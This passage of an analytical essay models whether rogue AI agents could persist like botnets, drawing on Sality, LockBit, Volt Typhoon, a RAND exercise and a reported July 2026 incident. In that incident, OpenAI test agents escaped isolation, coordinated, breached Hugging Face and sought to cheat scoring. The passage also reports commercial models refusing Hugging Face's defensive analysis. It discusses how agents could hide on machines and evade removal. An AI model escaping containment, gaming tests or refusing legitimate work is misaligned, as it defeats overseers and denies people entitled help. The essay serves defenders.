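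The owner of a hijacked gaming computer might notice an agent running on it. A top gaming card can draw more than 500 watts when busy. At 500 watts around the clock, it would use 12 kilowatt-hours a day and add about $54 a month to the electricity bill at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The computer would also be hot, noisy and slow at games. A bot on a router causes none of this. An agent that used the card only occasionally would be less noticeable but would get less done.

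A larger pool of suitable machines raises the maximum population, and it also raises the copying rate because agents spend less time searching. Suppose that suitable machines are so rare today that each agent makes one copy every 200 days (b = 0.005), while defenders remove 2.5% of agents a day (m = 0.025). The population would halve about every 35 days. If b rose in proportion to the number of suitable machines, the population would start to grow once that number had increased more than fivefold. If the number doubled every year, this would take about 2.3 years. If the new hosts' owners were also half as likely to notice an intruder, so that m fell to 0.0125, it would take about 1.3 years.

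Defenders would have some warning, because small models may later be able to do what the best closed models can do now. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% on Palisade's test in February 2026. If small models trail by 11 to 22 months, one running on a single gaming card would match that score between January and December 2027. Companies could use that time to secure the machines such a model could run on, starting with those that nobody checks.

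## Whether botnets persist because few people try to remove them

Some botnets have lasted partly because removing them was nobody's priority. Sality's main program stole only about $150,000 in eight years, and the botnet fell once defenders made a serious effort. But governments did prioritize the LockBit ransomware gang and the Volt Typhoon hackers, and both came back after takedowns. Rogue AI agents would probably attract a larger response than most botnets have, which could keep their numbers much lower. That response might still not reach agents in countries that refuse to help, or on machines that nobody is watching.

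### The argument from low priority

A typical botnet does a little harm to many people in many countries. Suppose one costs 100,000 victims $20 each. The total of $2 million might easily pay for a takedown, but no victim would spend more than $20 to stop it, and a country with 2% of the victims has only $40,000 at stake. A company that dismantles the botnet pays for work that benefits everyone else. Under these conditions, a botnet could last for decades even if defenders were able to destroy it in a year.

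People who expect enforcement to contain rogue agents can therefore argue that the botnet record understates what defenders could do. Software that copied itself around the world against everyone's wishes would alarm governments more than spam has, and they would respond with more money, staff and legal power.

Sality's earnings fit this argument. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main program, which hijacked cryptocurrency payments, stole at least 12.1 million roubles, or about $150,000, in eight years. That is less than $20,000 a year, and about $10 for each machine still infected at the end. The estimate leaves out Sality's other programs, so the full harm was larger. The operator also used the botnet for politics. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the botnet flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.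 Sality was not taken down until four and a half years later.

It's hard to tell how much of that delay was due to low priority, though. Sality had withstood the researchers' attacks in 2012, and defenders may have put little effort into removing it because the job looked so difficult.

Conficker is a clearer example of a botnet that persisted mostly because people lacked the will to remove it. Internet providers could have quarantined infected customers, but many apparently left the worm alone because it no longer seemed dangerous.

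If low priority were the whole explanation, targets that governments cared about should have stayed down.

### LockBit after the police operation

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or steal them, then demand payment. LockBit rented its software to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept 80% of each ransom. Trend Micro attributes between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit, so it was an obvious target for a takedown.

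Police moved against LockBit on 19 February 2024 in an international action called Operation Cronos. They disrupted its servers, seized data and arrested several people. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. According to Vali Cyber, the United States indicted and sanctioned him and published details of his passports and email addresses.

LockBit then declined for more than a year. Bitdefender (2026) reports that it dropped out of the ten most active gangs in October 2024 and claimed no victims from June to November 2025. An unknown person leaked LockBit's database in May 2025, so the police may not have caused all of the decline.

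The group launched a new version, LockBit 5.0, that September. Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* (2025) reports at least a dozen attacks that month. Both this count and Bitdefender's could be right, since a gang doesn't have to announce every attack. About half of the attacks used an older version, which criminals with no link to the group could have built from tools leaked in 2022.

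The table shows how far LockBit has recovered, measured by the victims that gangs name on their websites. Most of the figures come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). The last row is approximate because it compares a count from Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* with the average month in the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | LockBit's claimed victims | All gangs' claimed victims | LockBit's share |
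|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | | | 20–30% |
| October to December 2025 | 79 | 2,416 | 3% |
| January to March 2026 | 163 | 2,122 | 8% |
| 30 days to 16 November 2026 | 15 | about 940 | under 2% |

LockBit came back, but it has not come close to its old market share, and the latest figures suggest it is fading again. Check Point Research also warns that some of the gang's claims may be recycled or invented. Operation Cronos was fairly successful as a campaign against one gang.

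The operation against LockBit did much less to ransomware as a whole. Gangs claimed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024, when the operation took place. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they claimed a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point Research has repeatedly seen affiliates scatter after a takedown and join the surviving gangs. The Gentlemen, the third most active gang in early 2026, was founded by a criminal who had worked with LockBit and at least three other groups. The gang started with access to about 14,700 firewalls its operators had already hacked.

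Rogue agents could replace one another in a similar way. If defenders wiped out every copy of one model, agents running on another could move onto the same badly protected machines. The number of copies removed would then be a poor measure of the total number of agents.

Enforcement also seems to have moved some of the harm elsewhere. More than half of LockBit's victims used to be American, but only 21% were in early 2026, while the shares in Italy, Brazil and Turkey rose. Check Point Research suspects that the group is avoiding the countries that pursue it hardest, though the change could instead reflect where its new affiliates work. AI agents that noticed where they were being shut down could also shift toward countries with weaker enforcement, and they would not need to recruit anyone.

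### Volt Typhoon's routers

Volt Typhoon is a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water networks. American officials believe it was preparing for sabotage in a future conflict, so few takedown targets could have had a higher priority. The group disguised its traffic by sending it through a botnet of home and small-office routers.

In January 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI, under a court order, had deleted a botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their connections to the botnet. Most were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. The department warned that restarting a router would undo the FBI's changes and leave the router open to reinfection unless its owner took further steps.

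The operators tried to recapture devices while the FBI's operation was under way. The network company Lumen, which blocked traffic to their servers, judged that this attempt failed. But in November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding the botnet, again using outdated routers.

The FBI's action set the botnet back by several months, which could matter a great deal against hackers preparing for a war. But the conditions that had made the botnet possible remained. The FBI could change settings on American routers, but it could not make owners replace them, clean devices abroad by itself, or arrest people working for the Chinese state.

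Volt Typhoon is still imperfect evidence about AI agents. A state paid for the rebuilding, and agents that had to earn or steal their computing power might recover more slowly. The FBI also cleaned the routers only once, whereas a government facing rogue agents might clean them every week.

### What more effort can buy

Money and staff make it possible to reverse engineer a botnet, as happened with Sality, to plan how to close every channel at the same moment, and to keep looking after a takedown is announced. These efforts raise the removal rate m, and would probably raise it a lot on machines that belong to cooperative companies.

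More effort helps much less where defenders lack authority or information. A larger budget doesn't give American police the power to arrest someone in Russia, and an abuse team can't switch off a server it doesn't know about. Lack of information is easier to overcome than lack of authority, because better monitoring can reveal more machines, such as the many Mirai infections missing from the daily reports.

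A small example shows how these limits would affect a population of agents. Suppose that 500 suitable machines are out of the defenders' reach. Agents there disappear at only 1.25% a day, through faults and chance discoveries, and copy themselves to other machines in the group at 5% a day while there is plenty of room. By the formula used earlier, their number settles at

500 × (1 − 0.0125/0.05) = 375.

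No amount of effort elsewhere changes that figure, but an agreement that opened half of the 500 machines to defenders would halve it.

Defenders' effort would still determine how far the agents spread from there. Suppose each of the 375 also starts a copy on a reachable machine every 20 days, or about 19 new arrivals a day in total, and that agents on reachable machines copy themselves at 5% a day. The number of agents on reachable machines would settle at about 375 if defenders removed them after 10 days on average (18.75 / (0.1 − 0.05)), and at about 42 if defenders removed them after two days. A high-priority campaign could therefore make rogue agents rare in most of the world without ever eliminating them.

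### Would a state shelter rogue agents?

States that tolerate cybercriminals usually get something in return. The criminals mostly attack foreigners, they may do favours for the security services, and the police know where to find them if they misbehave. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and Khoroshev's gang is active again two years after the United States indicted him.

A government would have less reason to tolerate a rogue AI than a human botnet operator. Officials could not threaten the AI with prison or rely on it to leave local companies alone, and its copies might spread through the country's own networks. Most governments would have good reason to remove it, even if they disliked the government asking for help.

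But a state could fail to help without wanting to protect the agents. It might think the warning was false, suspect that a rival's intelligence agency controlled the agents, or lack people able to find the copies. If the agents ran on weights stolen from a leading American developer, it might prefer to capture a copy and study it. And if the agents mostly attacked its enemies, it might wait to see what happened.

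Better communication could reduce some of these problems. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help one government persuade the other that an attack was not deliberate. But it doesn't by itself oblige either government to search its data centres, and it would leave out Russia and other countries where agents might run.

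### American officials in a simulated crisis

Participants in exercises run by RAND asked for a way to contact China about rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. All the players in the last run were officials.

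The scenario began after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players discussed what to recommend. The scenario then jumped forward a week, and the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they had not communicated with anyone or revealed what they wanted.

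The players cared more about who had launched the attack than almost anything else. They wanted to prepare for Chinese military action around Taiwan if China was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks quickly if the attacker was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so misidentifying the attacker in the first week could have ruined the response. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

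The players were willing to act but often didn't know how. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they questioned whether the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that owned or built them. They also wanted ways to attack the agents directly, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, has examined the drawbacks of those weapons separately.

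Smith and colleagues report that many players thought that existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be "nearly impossible" because it had already spread so far. This is weak evidence that removal would fail, because the designers decided how far the agents would spread before the players could act, and the exercise didn't test any method of removing them. It is better evidence about priorities, because the players treated the agents as an emergency and were prepared to accept serious disruption to stop them, which no government has done for a botnet like Sality.

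The scenario also made that decision easy by starting with 26 deaths. The same officials might not get involved if agents quietly rented servers and paid their bills.

### Stopping OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A real incident in July 2026 offers more direct evidence. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, but it meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

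The dates below come mostly from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | took control of an internal software store at OpenAI | staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | overloaded the store and crashed it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | set up a new message board and reached the internet | OpenAI did not yet know |
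| 11–12 July | broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face's tools produced warnings |
| 13 July | continued in smaller numbers | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | gained control of more of OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, traced the attack to its own agents and stopped the tests |

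OpenAI had the first chance to stop the agents. On 27 June its staff knew that agents in a test were messaging each other and probing the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

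On 5 July, OpenAI carried out a small takedown, removing the compromised software store and the passwords the agents had been using. It failed in much the same way as other takedowns have. The agents built another message board three days later, and on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain control of the store.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems when an AI-assisted monitoring system connected the warnings, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that several tools had produced warnings, but nobody put them together while the attack was developing. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 58 hours after they first read files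 on the company's servers. During that period, they went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Lockout may have been easier because most of the attackers had already gone. METR found that a large fraction of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven it identified as the main coordinators of the attack. It thinks some outside process probably killed them but could not establish what that process was, so what stopped the attack is still partly unknown.

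The players in RAND's exercises had good grounds to worry about attribution. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first that OpenAI's models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which reported the break-in to the police without knowing which model was behind it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. That was a week after the lockout, even though the two companies were in contact and neither had a reason to suspect a foreign government.

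Hugging Face also had a problem that more staff would not have solved. It wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. Defenders could avoid the delay of switching models by choosing and testing such a model beforehand.

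Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it put far more effort into the incident than anyone put into fighting Sality over a comparable period. It mobilised teams across the company and hired CrowdStrike. METR alone used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, more than twice what Sality's main program stole in eight years. So people seem to take rogue agents more seriously than ordinary malware, at least after a well-known company has been attacked. The same agents had received a routine response in June, when they had harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

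The incident is much weaker evidence that a large response would remove a population of agents, because the agents' models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. The agents sent commands to other companies' machines, and in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and it didn't need a court order or another country's help.

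The agents also weren't trying to survive, or they would have looked for another machine when their passwords stopped working. Instead, one reported the problem on the message board, and another assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The shutdown took time even though OpenAI was searching its own computers for models it had trained itself. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving the main model's family and locked away the weights by 23 July, then found another, little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Defenders looking for agents on rented or stolen machines would start without knowing where any of the copies were.
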